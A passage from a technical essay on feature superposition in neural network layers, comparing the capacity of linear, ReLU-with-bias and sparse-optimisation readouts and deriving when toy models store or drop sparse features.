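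Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version for fixed directions. If the directions have low coherence and are nearly tight, meaning they cover all dimensions almost evenly, a dot product with a bias and a ReLU identifies exactly the active features on most inputs. The expected number of active features can be as high as order $d/\log n$. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) has a similar result for thresholding at half the smallest nonzero value. It still requires the largest cosine to be small, but unlike $k\mu < ½$, this condition does not get stricter as more features become active.

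### What the estimate assumes

The estimate of 37 assumes that features fire independently. Suppose an inactive feature reads as active when the eight features best aligned with it all fire. If each of the eight fires independently on one input in 27,000, all eight fire together on about four inputs in $10^{36}$. If they belong to one topic and fire together on one input in a thousand, the false positive occurs just as often. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference can be treated as unstructured noise only when features are sparse and weakly correlated. Correlated firing can also help a readout, depending on how the feature directions line up.

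Even under independent firing, the number of active features varies around 37 from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 6. Inputs with more active features produce many more errors, so this variation raises the expected number of false positives to about 0.36, from about 0.07 if every input had exactly 37 active features. Most of these false positives come from inputs with 43 or more active features.

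The estimate also assumes that every active feature has value 1. In general, the variance of the cross-talk is the sum of the squared values divided by $d$, so one strong feature can contribute more than all the others combined. If one of the 37 active features has value 10 and the rest have value 1, the squared values add up to 136, the same as for 136 active features with value 1. The expected number of false positives then rises from 0.07 to about 3,000.

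Thresholding can also miss weak features. Guo and colleagues draw the values of active features uniformly between 0 and 2, so about a quarter of them fall below ½. A threshold at ½ would miss most of these, however few features were active. A lower threshold would find more of them but let in more false positives. *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* gives a sufficient number of measurements for thresholding that grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero values. A ratio of 10 makes the sufficient width 100 times as large as a ratio of 1 does.

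The last assumption is that the overlaps are isotropic, meaning that the directions spread evenly over the space and the cosines average to zero. If all the directions lie in half the dimensions, the noise variance doubles and the limit falls from 37 to 18.

Interference is worse when the average cosine is nonzero, because the overlaps no longer cancel. With an average cosine of 0.02, 37 active features add about 0.74 to the reading of every other feature, and nearly every inactive feature is wrongly read as active. The average cosines that Luisto measured between token embeddings were all about 0.02 or larger.

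A bias can subtract the 0.74, but an error with a standard deviation of about 0.12 remains because the number of active features varies from input to input. This error and the ordinary cross-talk together produce roughly 600 false positives. A dot product with the feature's own direction can't remove the error, but a readout vector orthogonal to the component that the directions share would.

The same problem arises in signal processing. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) describes how Tropp, and later Candès and Plan, proved guarantees for most sets of active entries if the nonzero values are independent with median zero. The cross-talk then cancels because the values vary in sign. Feature values in neural networks are usually assumed to be positive, so the cancellation has to come from the signs of the cosines.

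Average coherence measures how well the cosines between feature directions cancel. Each direction has an average signed cosine with all the others, and the average coherence is the largest of these averages in absolute value. With $k$ active features, the average cross-talk on any feature is at most about $k$ times the average coherence. If the average coherence is of order $1/d$, the average cross-talk from 37 active features at width $d = 4{,}096$ is of order 0.01, far below the threshold.

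*Two are better than one* (2011) combines average coherence with ordinary coherence. If the largest cosine is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the average coherence is of order $1/d$, the encoding nearly preserves the length of most vectors with up to order $d/\log n$ nonzero values. Bajwa and colleagues used both measures to show that a single thresholding step works for most sets of active entries, whatever their nonzero values.

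## What different readouts can recover

The limit of about 37 active features applies to a readout that takes a dot product and then a threshold, on typical inputs. Other readouts recover more or fewer features from the same activations. The number any readout can recover also depends on whether it must be right on every input or only on most.

### Two features in one dimension

As mentioned in the first section, Shi and colleagues store two features in opposite directions in a layer of width 1. The activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

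A linear readout estimates $x_1$ with a straight line in $h$, and the best line is $p + h/2$. The share of variance that it explains is the squared correlation between $x_1$ and $h$:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x_1,h)^2}{\text{Var}(x_1)\,\text{Var}(h)} = \frac{(p(1-p))^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12$$

The probability $p$ cancels, so the readout does no better when the features are rarer. At $p = 0.01$ the estimate of $x_1$ is 0.51 when only feature 1 is active, 0.01 when neither is, and −0.49 when only feature 2 is. The correct value in the last two cases is 0, but a line that rises from $h = 0$ to $h = 1$ must also fall from $h = 0$ to $h = -1$.

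The ReLU readout estimates $x_1$ as $h$ when $h$ is positive and as 0 otherwise, and does the same with $-h$ for $x_2$. It is wrong only when both features are active, because then $h = 0$ and it reads both as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$ and costs each feature a squared error of 1, so the share of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This share is 99% at $p = 0.01$ and falls to ½ at $p = 1/3$. For features more common than that, the straight line does better.

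The alternative to sharing the dimension is to store one feature exactly and drop the other. Shi and colleagues give a squared error of $p$ for the dropped feature and $2p^2$ for the shared pair, so sharing has a lower error when $p < ½$. They also note that guessing the dropped feature's average is better than guessing zero. That guess lowers the error to $p(1-p)$, and sharing is then better only when $p < 1/3$. With the linear readout, the shared pair's total error is also exactly $p(1-p)$, so without the ReLU, putting two features in one dimension is no better than storing one and guessing the other's average.

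The limit of ½ is a special case of a general limit. The responses of $n$ readings to $n$ features form an $n \times n$ table, where entry $(i, j)$ is how much feature $j$ contributes to reading $i$. A perfect linear readout would make this table the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But every reading passes through $d$ dimensions, so the table has rank at most $d$. Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features of equal variance, any linear readout leaves at least $n - d$ features' worth of variance unexplained, so it explains at most $d/n$ of the variance on average. This bound is ½ for the opposite pair, ⅖ for the pentagon, and 0.4% for one million features at width 4,096.

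This is consistent with the typical-case guarantee, under which linear readings of those million features come within ½ of the true values on most inputs. The two results are compatible because a rare feature has very little variance. With 37 of the million features active, each feature fires on one input in 27,000, and its value has a standard deviation of 0.006. The cross-talk has a standard deviation of 0.095, about 16 times as large. A reading with an error of that size easily separates an active feature from an inactive one, but it estimates the feature's value worse, on average, than a constant guess of zero. The linear readout with the smallest squared error therefore shrinks each reading by a factor of about $n/d = 244$, which brings nearly all its outputs close to zero.

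### Filtering interference with a ReLU and a bias

A ReLU helps because it sets negative readings to zero. An inactive feature's reading consists only of cross-talk, so the ReLU removes it whenever it is negative. An active feature with value 1 has a reading around 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. In special arrangements, such as the opposite pair or three directions at 120 degrees, a single active feature produces only negative cross-talk, so the ReLU removes all of it.

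With one million random directions, about half the inactive features receive positive cross-talk, which a ReLU passes through unchanged. A negative bias removes it by subtracting a fixed amount from every reading before the ReLU, including the readings of active features.

The table shows this trade-off for width 4,096, with 37 active features of value 1 and cross-talk modelled as normally distributed noise. Each entry is the squared error summed over features and averaged over inputs. A readout that always outputs zero would have an error of 37.

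| Bias | Error on inactive features | Error on active features | Total | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 | 0.3 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| −0.1 | 610 | 0.7 | 610 | 750 |
| −0.2 | 38 | 1.8 | 40 | 60 |
| −0.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.01 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | under 0.001 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 1.3 |

A ReLU without a bias gives more than 100 times the error of always outputting zero, because half a million small errors add up. A bias of −0.3 removes almost all of them and leaves an error of 4.7, or 13% of the error from outputting zero. Most of what remains comes from the active features, whose outputs the bias lowers to around 0.7.

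The last column shows the outputs multiplied by a constant that brings a feature of value 1 back to 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues do this with a bias of about −½ and a factor of 2. Their bias also subtracts the average cross-talk that each feature receives, which matters when the directions share a common component.

With a bias of −½, rescaling by a factor of 2 restores only a feature value of 1. A value of 1.5 reads as 2, and 0.8 reads as 0.6. A value of 0.4 usually reads as 0, and no rescaling can recover it. The factor also doubles the standard deviation of the cross-talk on active features, from 0.095 to 0.19. The readout is good at identifying which features are active when they have similar values, but much worse at measuring values that vary.

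### One linear readout that works on every input

The table averages over inputs. Garg and colleagues ask for much more. They want one set of feature directions $w_i$ and one set of readout vectors $r_i$ such that every reading $r_i \cdot h$ is within ε of the true value, for every set of at most $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that the smallest width that allows this lies between two bounds:

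$$c\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k} \;\le\; d \;\le\; C\,k^2 \log n$$

The constants $c$ and $C$ depend only on ε. The lower bound holds when ε is larger than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/n}$. For a million features and ε = ½, this allows $k$ up to 36.

The upper bound on the width comes from the previous section's coherence guarantee, with an allowed error of ε instead of ½. Random directions can keep every pairwise cosine below $\varepsilon/k$ once the width reaches about $4k^2 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$.

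The lower bound is harder because, as earlier examples showed, feature directions can overlap strongly without harm if the readout vectors avoid the overlap. Garg and colleagues therefore work with the table of responses $r_i \cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each reading has to respond to its own feature, and its rank is at most $d$. The proof then has three steps:

1. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that an $m \times m$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η in size has rank at least of order $\log m / (\eta^2 \log(1/\eta))$. With $\eta = \varepsilon/k$, this is of order $(k^2/\log k) \log m$ for fixed ε. If $d$ is smaller, some entry off the diagonal exceeds $\varepsilon/k$, which means that one feature interferes noticeably with the reading of another.
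2. One such pair does no harm, because its interference is only a little over $\varepsilon/k$. So they apply Alon's result to every subset of $n/(4k+1)$ features instead of to the whole table. Every subset of that size must contain an interfering pair.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines that a graph can have if every subset of a given size contains one. Here the number is large enough that some single reading receives interference above $\varepsilon/k$ from at least $2k$ features.

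At least $k$ of those $2k$ contributions have the same sign. If $k$ features with same-sign contributions are the only ones active, each with value 1, the interference exceeds $k \cdot \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$, and the reading is wrong. For a million features and $k = 10$, the subsets have about 24,400 members, and some reading has 20 interfering features, at least ten of which shift it in the same direction.

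The bounds differ by roughly a factor of $\log k$. Alon's result has an unspecified constant, so the lower bound gives no concrete number for a layer of width 4,096. The best explicit guarantee at that width is still 31 active features, using mutually unbiased bases.

### Why a bias and a ReLU keep the k² cost

Garg and colleagues prove that a ReLU readout does not avoid the roughly quadratic growth of width with the number of active features, even though the argument for nonlinear readouts is that they filter out interference. Their Theorem 12 concerns features that are either 0 or 1 and a readout that only has to determine which are active. Each feature has its own readout vector and threshold, and its reading must exceed the threshold exactly when the feature is active. For this to work for every set of at most $k$ active features, with $k < \sqrt{n}$, the width must be at least of order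 $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$.

The proof reuses the three steps. Scale each readout vector so that its response to its own feature is 1. The threshold for feature $i$ then lies between 0, the reading on an empty input, and 1, the reading when feature $i$ is active alone. If the width is too small, some reading $i$ receives contributions larger than $1/k$, all of the same sign, from $k$ other features. When the contributions are positive, those features together push the reading above 1 while feature $i$ is absent, which is a false positive. When they are negative, they cancel the signal of an active feature $i$, which is a miss. (The negative case needs contributions slightly above $1/k$, which changes only the constant.)

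Their Corollary 13 extends this to a readout with a bias and any increasing activation function. An increasing function never reverses the order of two readings. So if a ReLU output separates the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, some threshold on the linear reading does too, and Theorem 12 applies. GELU, which many transformers use instead of ReLU, dips slightly below zero, so it is not increasing everywhere. But its output is positive exactly when its input is, so the same bound applies to a detector that checks for a positive output.

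The opposite pair fits this result. The ReLU raised the explained variance from ½ to 99% by replacing the wrong estimates on inactive features with zeros, but it did not help tell the features apart. When at most one feature is active, $h > ½$ already identifies feature 1 and $h < -½$ identifies feature 2. When both are active, every readout fails.

This result weakens the claim that nonlinear readout sets the useful limit. If the readout must work for every pattern of active features, filtering with a bias and a ReLU can improve the constant but not the dependence on $k$. Shi and colleagues are less precise about this class of readout. In their comparison of decoders, they write that the width for a linear map followed by a nonlinearity depends on the activation function and the inputs, and that the linear lower bound does not apply to decoders with additional nonlinear computation. This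 is accurate for the bound on reading values linearly, but they leave out its extension to thresholds, biases and increasing activations.

### What changes on typical inputs

The lower bound concerns the worst case, whereas the estimate of 37 active features concerns the typical case. Garg and colleagues' proof needs only one bad set of $k$ features, and a million features have about $3 \times 10^{53}$ sets of ten. As the previous section showed, bad sets almost never occur when features fire independently but can be common when they fire together.

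Requiring accurate readings on most inputs rather than every input also makes the required width grow in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^2$. Vompa's guarantee, which has this scaling, applies to plain linear readings without a ReLU. The ReLU and bias don't change how the width grows with $k$, but a clean typical-case readout still needs them to turn readings with small errors on a million features into outputs that are exactly zero on nearly all the inactive ones.

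Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a test, for any given set of directions, of whether a dot product, a bias and a ReLU can handle every input with $k$ active features. Suppose all directions have length 1 and all feature values are 0 or 1. The worst false positive for feature $i$ comes from the $k$ features whose cosines with it are most positive, and the worst miss comes from the $k-1$ features whose cosines with it are most negative. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature, the absolute values of these cosines sum to less than 1.

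Their illustration uses 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with a cosine of 1/7 or −1/7 between every pair. With $k$ features active, the test requires $(2k-1)/7 < 1$, so the readout works on every input with up to three active features. The plotted example has six active features, twice the guaranteed number, and a threshold of 6/7 still separates them from the other 44. The test is easy to run on any set of directions with known cosines.

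### Sparse optimisation

A readout can avoid the quadratic scaling if its output for one feature takes the other features into account. Suppose we add a third feature, "question", with direction (0, 1), to the cat and happy features from the first section, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If only happy is active, with value 10, the activations are (6, 8), and the dot products are 6 for cat, 10 for happy and 8 for question. A threshold low enough to detect cat at value 6 would report all three features.

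But only two simple combinations explain the activations. One is happy at 10, and the other is cat at 6 with question at 8. Basis pursuit, the standard form of sparse optimisation, chooses the combination whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

$$\text{minimise } |x_1| + \dots + |x_n| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 w_1 + \dots + x_n w_n = h$$

The sums are 10 and 14, so basis pursuit correctly returns 10 for happy and zero for the others. Minimising the number of nonzero values directly would require searching an enormous number of combinations. Minimising the sum of absolute values usually gives the same answer and can be done efficiently with linear programming.

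The central result of compressed sensing, which Garg and colleagues use as their point of comparison, is that with suitable directions, a width of order $k \log(n/k)$ is enough for basis pursuit to recover every vector with at most $k$ nonzero values exactly. Like the guarantee for linear readout, this one covers every pattern of nonzero values, but the width grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. It also holds for values of any size, whereas a threshold readout fails badly when one feature is ten times as strong as the rest.

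The directions have to meet a condition stronger than low pairwise overlap. The restricted isometry property is sufficient. It requires the map from features to activations to nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector, and random directions have it with high probability. Shi and colleagues point out that anyone applying the guarantee to a trained network has to check that the network's directions have such a property.

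For the constant, Donoho and Tanner (2010), in *Precise Undersampling Theorems*, give a sharp result for typical sparse vectors. When the dimensions are large and $k$ is much smaller than $n$, basis pursuit succeeds if

$$d \gtrsim 2k \ln\frac{n}{d}$$

and fails if the width is appreciably smaller. For $d$ = 4,096 and one million features, $\ln(n/d)$ is 5.5, so the limit is about 370 active features.

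Ten times as many features can therefore be active as with a threshold readout. With 100 active features, a threshold at ½ gives about 690 false positives, while basis pursuit typically recovers all 100 values exactly. These figures apply when the activations contain only the sum of features. Any other content acts as noise and makes the recovery approximate.

On typical inputs, the tenfold gain comes from constants and logarithmic factors, since both limits are proportional to $d$ divided by a logarithm. Sparse optimisation changes the power of $k$ only when the readout must be right on every input.

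Donoho and Tanner drew random problems with 1,600 possible entries, 200 for each combination of the number of measurements and the number of nonzero values. The success rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero within a narrow band around the predicted limit. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009), they ran millions of such problems with several kinds of random matrices. Differences in where the transition occurred were too small to see by eye, and they shrank as the problems grew. The result may therefore extend to networks, whose directions are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, but the experiments did not include directions that a network had learned.

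Feature values are usually nonnegative, which can make them much easier to recover. If the feature directions come from the lowest frequencies of a Fourier transform, $2k + 1$ dimensions are enough to recover every nonnegative vector with up to $k$ nonzero values, however many features there are. By this result, a layer of width 4,096 could have 2,047 active features out of a million. But neighbouring directions would have a cosine of about 0.99997, so a tiny amount of noise could make the readout return a neighbouring feature instead of the correct one. Exact-recovery theorems therefore don't give a network's practical capacity, because networks compute with limited precision and their activations contain other content.

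### One layer performs one step

A network layer applies a linear map, adds a bias and passes the result through a fixed nonlinearity. This is the first round of iterative soft-thresholding, a standard method for sparse optimisation, but a layer cannot run an optimisation algorithm to completion.

Each round of the method computes the activations that the current estimate of the feature values would produce, subtracts them from the real activations, and takes the dot product of the remainder with every feature direction. It then adds a fraction of these dot products to the estimate, subtracts a bias, and applies a ReLU. If the estimate starts at zero, the remainder in the first round is the full activation vector, so that round's output is exactly that of one layer.

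In the example with cat, happy and question, suppose each round adds half of the new readings and subtracts a bias of 1. The first round takes half of 6, 10 and 8, minus 1, which gives 2 for cat, 4 for happy and 3 for question, so all three features appear to be present. The second round gives 1.8, 4.2 and 2.9. After a little over twenty rounds, cat and question have both reached zero, and happy settles at 8 instead of 10 because of the bias. A smaller bias would bring happy closer to 10 but take more rounds.

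*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves a general version of this limitation. When $n > d$, no single linear map followed by a nonlinearity can exactly recover every vector with $k$ nonzero values. The paper explains that earlier positive results for one-layer readouts do not conflict with this because they assume a particular distribution of inputs and guarantee recovery only for most of them, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues do. Readouts with several rounds or several layers can perform nearly as well as sparse optimisation.

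*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares FISTA, a faster version of the iterative method that runs separately on each input, with sparse autoencoders, whose encoder is usually a single layer. As the number of dimensions grows, FISTA improves abruptly to near-perfect recovery, and the transition fits a width of about $2k\ln(n/k)$. For a million features at width 4,096, this formula gives a limit of about 250 active features. Using $n/d$ in the logarithm instead gives about 370, so a range of 250 to 370 is more reasonable than a single number. The sparse autoencoders stay between 0.2 and 0.5 on a correlation score with a maximum of 1, even with far more dimensions than FISTA needs.

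This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that a single step loses most of the information. The same paper reports a test that replaces the encoder with FISTA while keeping the autoencoder's learned directions fixed, and the gap does not close. The poor performance in that test comes mostly from having learned the wrong directions. The experiment is therefore less informative about how well one layer could read features whose directions it already had, as in a network that learned to write and read its own features.

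Successive layers of a transformer could in principle carry out successive rounds, since each layer can subtract something from the residual stream before the next layer reads it. But a full round keeps an estimate for every feature, and a typical feed-forward layer at width 4,096 has 16,384 neurons, too few to hold separate estimates for a million features. Garg and colleagues make the related point that a layer contains only as many linear readouts as it has neurons, and they leave the capacity of two-layer readouts as an open problem.

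*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes that researchers face the same difficulty, since they would need a sparse-coding algorithm that scales to tens of millions of features. But a researcher who knew the feature directions could run the algorithm on one activation vector for as long as necessary. With 200 active features at width 4,096, this could recover every value, whereas a layer that thresholds its readings once would produce about 12,000 false positives. Finding a feature with a solver is therefore weak evidence that the next layer can read it.

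## When a network stores a feature and when it drops it

The limits so far assume that every feature already has a direction, and they concern how many features can be active before a readout fails. But training can also drop a feature by shrinking its vector to zero. This lowers the network's loss whenever the feature's interference with the others would add more to the loss than representing the feature would remove.

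### A network that rebuilds its input

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2022 with a small network, now the standard toy model of superposition:

1. The input is a list of $n$ feature values. Each is 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $d$ activations, $h = Wx$. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and training can change their lengths as well as their angles.
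3. The readout is the dot product, bias and ReLU of the earlier sections. It is "tied", meaning that it uses the same matrix $W$ that wrote the features.
4. The loss is the squared difference between output and input, summed over features and weighted by each feature's importance.

The network's only task is to rebuild its input. The length of a feature's direction is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it drops it.

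Without the ReLU, and with equal importance, the loss depends on two sums:

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

A linear network's loss has two terms. The first falls as more features get directions of length 1, and the second measures interference between features. Together they mean that the network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions. Adding a ReLU and a bias filters out negative and small positive interference, so the second term overstates the error from interference when features are rare.

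### From right angles to pairs and polygons

The first experiments gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were present on every input, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

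The earlier example of two equally important features in one dimension shows why the arrangement changes. For features that are always 1 when active, storing an opposite pair gave a lower loss than dropping one feature when $p < 1/3$. With values between 0 and 1, dropping a feature and guessing its average gives a loss equal to its variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. The pair has an average loss of $p^2/3$, because each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values when both features are active. The pair therefore has the lower loss when $p < 4/7$. Elhage and colleagues compared such formulas over a range of sparsity and importance. The loss curves of the arrangements cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly, and their trained networks changed arrangement at about the same points.

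They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how many dimensions each stored feature took up. The average fell as the features became rarer, but it stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity, where the features formed opposite pairs. Individual features clustered at other fractions:

| Dimensions per feature | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron, four features in three dimensions |
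| 2/3 | Triangle, three features in two dimensions |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair |
| 2/5 | Pentagon, five features in two dimensions |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism, eight features in three dimensions |

These small shapes sit in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model. They also found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of stored features. These findings leave open what determines how many features are stored when there are thousands of features and dimensions, and many features are active at once.

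### Ten thousand equal features

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of network on their 10,000 features, which were equally important and equally likely to be active, with 50 active on average. Active values were uniform between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3. Every run started from 10,000 random directions of length 1 and took 30,000 training steps, with fresh random inputs at each step.

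At small widths, the features split into two groups, one with directions of length around 1 and the other with directions that had shrunk almost to zero. The biases split the same way. Nothing in the data distinguished the features, so which ones the network dropped must have been random.

To count the stored features, Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio, where $s_i$ is the length of feature $i$'s direction:

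$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}$$

If 4,000 directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, $r$ is 4,000. As width increased, $r$ rose smoothly until it reached 10,000 at the critical width, where the two groups merged into one. The loss fell slowly below the critical width and roughly as $1/d$ above it. Ten runs with different random seeds gave almost identical results.

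The network used superposition even below the critical width, since $r$ was always larger than $d$. It can always store one more feature by placing it opposite a feature that has a dimension to itself. At $p = 0.005$, this removes a loss of 0.0066 and adds only about 0.00003, because the two features are rarely active together. Storing exactly $d$ features at right angles is therefore never the best arrangement when features are rare and independent.

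### The cost of dropping and the cost of storing

Guo and colleagues explain the transition with an approximation in which $r$ features have directions of equal length $s$ and equal bias, and the other $n - r$ have no direction at all. A dropped feature costs its variance, which for these values is

$$\tfrac43\,p - p^2 \;\approx\; \tfrac43\,\frac{k}{n}$$

For $k$ = 50 and $n$ = 10,000 this is 0.0066, whatever the width.

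The cost of a stored feature comes from cross-talk. The approximation treats cross-talk as normally distributed noise, and it gives the feature directions the smallest mean squared cosine that the Welch bound allows. If $k_r$ of the stored features are active, the noise has variance

$$k_r \times \tfrac43 \times \frac{r-d}{d\,(r-1)}$$

The factor 4/3 is the mean square of an active value. With all 10,000 features stored, 50 of them active and a width of 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.24. The approximation then minimises the loss jointly over the length, the bias and the number of stored features $r$.

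For a wide layer, the result can be worked out by hand:

1. With $d$ much smaller than $n$ and all features stored, the noise variance is about $\sigma^2 = \tfrac43 k/d$.
2. Inactive features outnumber active ones by $n/k$, here 200 to 1, so the bias has to block nearly all the noise on them. The best bias is about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/k)}$ standard deviations below zero, or 3.3 of them here.
3. This bias also shifts every active reading down. Lengthening the directions, like the rescaling in the previous section, can correct the shift at only one feature value. With values between 0 and 2, a quarter of the squared shift remains as error, which is $\tfrac14 \times 2\ln(n/k) \times \sigma^2$.
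4. A feature is active on a fraction $k/n$ of inputs, so multiplying by this fraction gives its average cost:

$$\frac{2}{3}\,\frac{k^2}{n\,d}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

Unlike the loss from dropping features, the loss from storing them falls as the width grows. It rises with the square of $k$, because when more features are active, the network has more of them to read and each reading is noisier.

### The critical width

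Setting the two costs equal gives a width of $\tfrac12 k \ln(n/k)$, or 132. This is where storing a feature costs as much as dropping it, if only that feature's own error counts. But a stored feature also adds noise to the reading of every other stored feature. The total cost of $r$ stored features grows as $r^2$, so adding one more raises the total by twice that feature's own error. This doubles the width at which it pays to store everything:

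$$d^* = k \ln\frac{n}{k} = 50 \times 5.30 \approx 265$$

Below the critical width $d^*$, the best number of stored features is $n\,d/d^*$. The resulting loss, as a fraction of the loss from dropping every feature, is $1 - d/(2d^*)$ below the critical width and $d^*/(2d)$ above it.

| Width | Features stored | Loss, as a share of dropping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2,500 | 88% |
| 132 | 5,000 | 75% |
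| 265 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 530 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 1,325 | 10,000 | 10% |

Far below the critical width, the loss per feature is therefore close to $\tfrac43 k/n$, which is proportional to $k$ and hardly depends on the width. Far above it, the loss is the storage loss from step 4, which is nearly quadratic in $k$ and inversely proportional to $d$. The trained networks followed both patterns.

Guo and colleagues did not locate the measured transition exactly. For 50 active features, they treat the trained networks as storing everything at widths of 350 and above, so the estimate of 265 is roughly right. The evidence for the scaling is stronger, because when they repeated the experiment with different numbers of active features and divided each width by $k \ln(n/k)$, the transitions lined up.

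The constant in front of $k \ln(n/k)$ is less reliable. The hand calculation assumes that the noise is small compared with the feature values, but at width 265 its standard deviation is 0.5, half the average active value. A bias of 3.3 standard deviations would be −1.6, enough to silence many active features. The assumption holds at the critical width only if $\ln(n/k)$ is large, and here it is only 5.3.

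The calculation also gives the wrong answer when the spread of the feature values changes. For values with mean 1 and variance $\sigma_v^2$, the general formula is

$$d^* = \frac{4\sigma_v^2}{1 + \sigma_v^2}\; k \ln\frac{n}{k}$$

If every active value is exactly 1, the hand calculation gives a critical width of zero, but in the trained networks the critical width rises as the values become more alike. The approximation predicts the right trend when Guo and colleagues minimise the full loss numerically, so the error comes from the simplifications in the hand calculation. The value 265 is therefore close to the measured transition partly by luck.

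A stored feature also can't always be read accurately. At the critical width, the loss is still half its value with nothing stored. The earlier estimate for clean detection with a threshold, $d = 8k \ln n$, gives a width of about 3,700 for 50 active features out of 10,000, which is fourteen times the critical width. Even ordinary basis pursuit needs a width of about 360 to recover the values exactly, by Donoho and Tanner's formula. The critical width has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound, but it is the width at which storing every feature starts to lower the loss.

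### Why dropped features are not short of directions

Guo and colleagues' networks start with all 10,000 features on separate random directions. At small widths, training shrinks thousands of these directions to almost nothing. A shortage of directions cannot explain why the networks fail to store these features, because the directions were there from the beginning.

By the Welch bound, the smallest possible mean squared cosine at width 132 is 0.00738 for 5,000 directions and 0.00748 for 10,000. Storing the second 5,000 features therefore raises the average overlap by only about 1%, but it doubles the average number of active stored features from 25 to 50, which doubles the noise variance on every reading.

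The two explanations also differ in whether storage depends on the number of active features. With 50 of the 10,000 features active, the formula predicts that a network of width 256 stores almost all 10,000. If 200 are active, the critical width rises to about 780, and the formula predicts that the same network stores only about 3,300. The packing count doesn't depend on how many features are active. At width 256, mutually unbiased bases supply 33,024 directions, with no cosine above 1/16.

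Deriving the tolerance from $k$, as Garg and colleagues do, makes $k$ the limit again. This would answer a defender of packing bounds who argued that a tolerance of 1/16 is too loose for 200 active features.

### Two earlier accounts of the loss

Two earlier papers had found parts of this result. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved the toy model for equal features when $n$ is large. Their network writes the features with one matrix and reads them with a separate one.

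In the trained networks, every reading responded to its own feature with nearly the same strength, and all the biases were nearly equal and negative. With 512 features and $p$ = 4.5%, for example, the response was 1.29 and the bias −0.18, each varying by only about 0.01 between features. Each reading's responses to other features looked like random noise, and their combined effect approached a normal distribution as $n$ grew. Cowsik and colleagues proved a lower bound on the variance of this noise. The bound is similar to the Welch bound and holds even when the reading vectors differ from the feature directions.

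They then built a network that reaches the floor without training its matrices. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other, and kept only $d$ of its columns. Each row, suitably scaled, became a feature direction. The table of dot products between these directions has a fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug, while the trained network's table is irregular. The two networks still had nearly the same loss, which supports the approach of Guo and colleagues, in which only the average squared overlap matters.

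For rare features, Cowsik and colleagues derive a loss per feature of order $k/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $k$, and of order $k^2/(nd)$, up to a logarithm, when $d$ is much larger than $k$. Guo and colleagues' formulas have the same form on either side of their transition.

Cowsik and colleagues also show that a different activation function would not help much. Even if a readout were given the exact set of active features, each reading of an active value would still contain noise, and any estimate from that one reading has an average squared error of at least a constant times the noise variance. The loss is therefore at least of order $k^2/(nd)$ for any readout that processes each reading separately or only selects which readings to keep. The bound does not apply to sparse optimisation, which uses all the readings together.

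The two papers disagree about narrow layers. In networks with 128 features, Cowsik and colleagues saw large differences in how strongly features were represented when $p$ and $d/n$ were both small. They attributed these differences to the small number of features and reported that they faded everywhere as $n$ grew. Guo and colleagues found that the differences persist at 10,000 features. Their condition for storing every feature can be written as $d/n > p \ln(1/p)$, which does not depend on $n$, so adding features at fixed $p$ and $d/n$ should not remove the differences. The separate reading matrix might explain the disagreement, but neither paper tests this.

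The second account comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which shares two authors with the 2026 paper. They controlled how many features the toy model stored by changing its weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. Ordinary weight decay left many features with directions near length zero, while negative weight decay pushed every direction towards length 1.

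When the network dropped features, the loss matched the total contribution of the dropped ones, 4/3 times the sum of their firing probabilities. When it stored all features, the loss fell approximately as $1/d$ over a wide range of firing probabilities, because the squared overlaps between directions shrink as $1/d$. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to make the network store all features, so their experiment doesn't show when doing so lowers the loss. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, so the transition in their networks comes from the loss alone.

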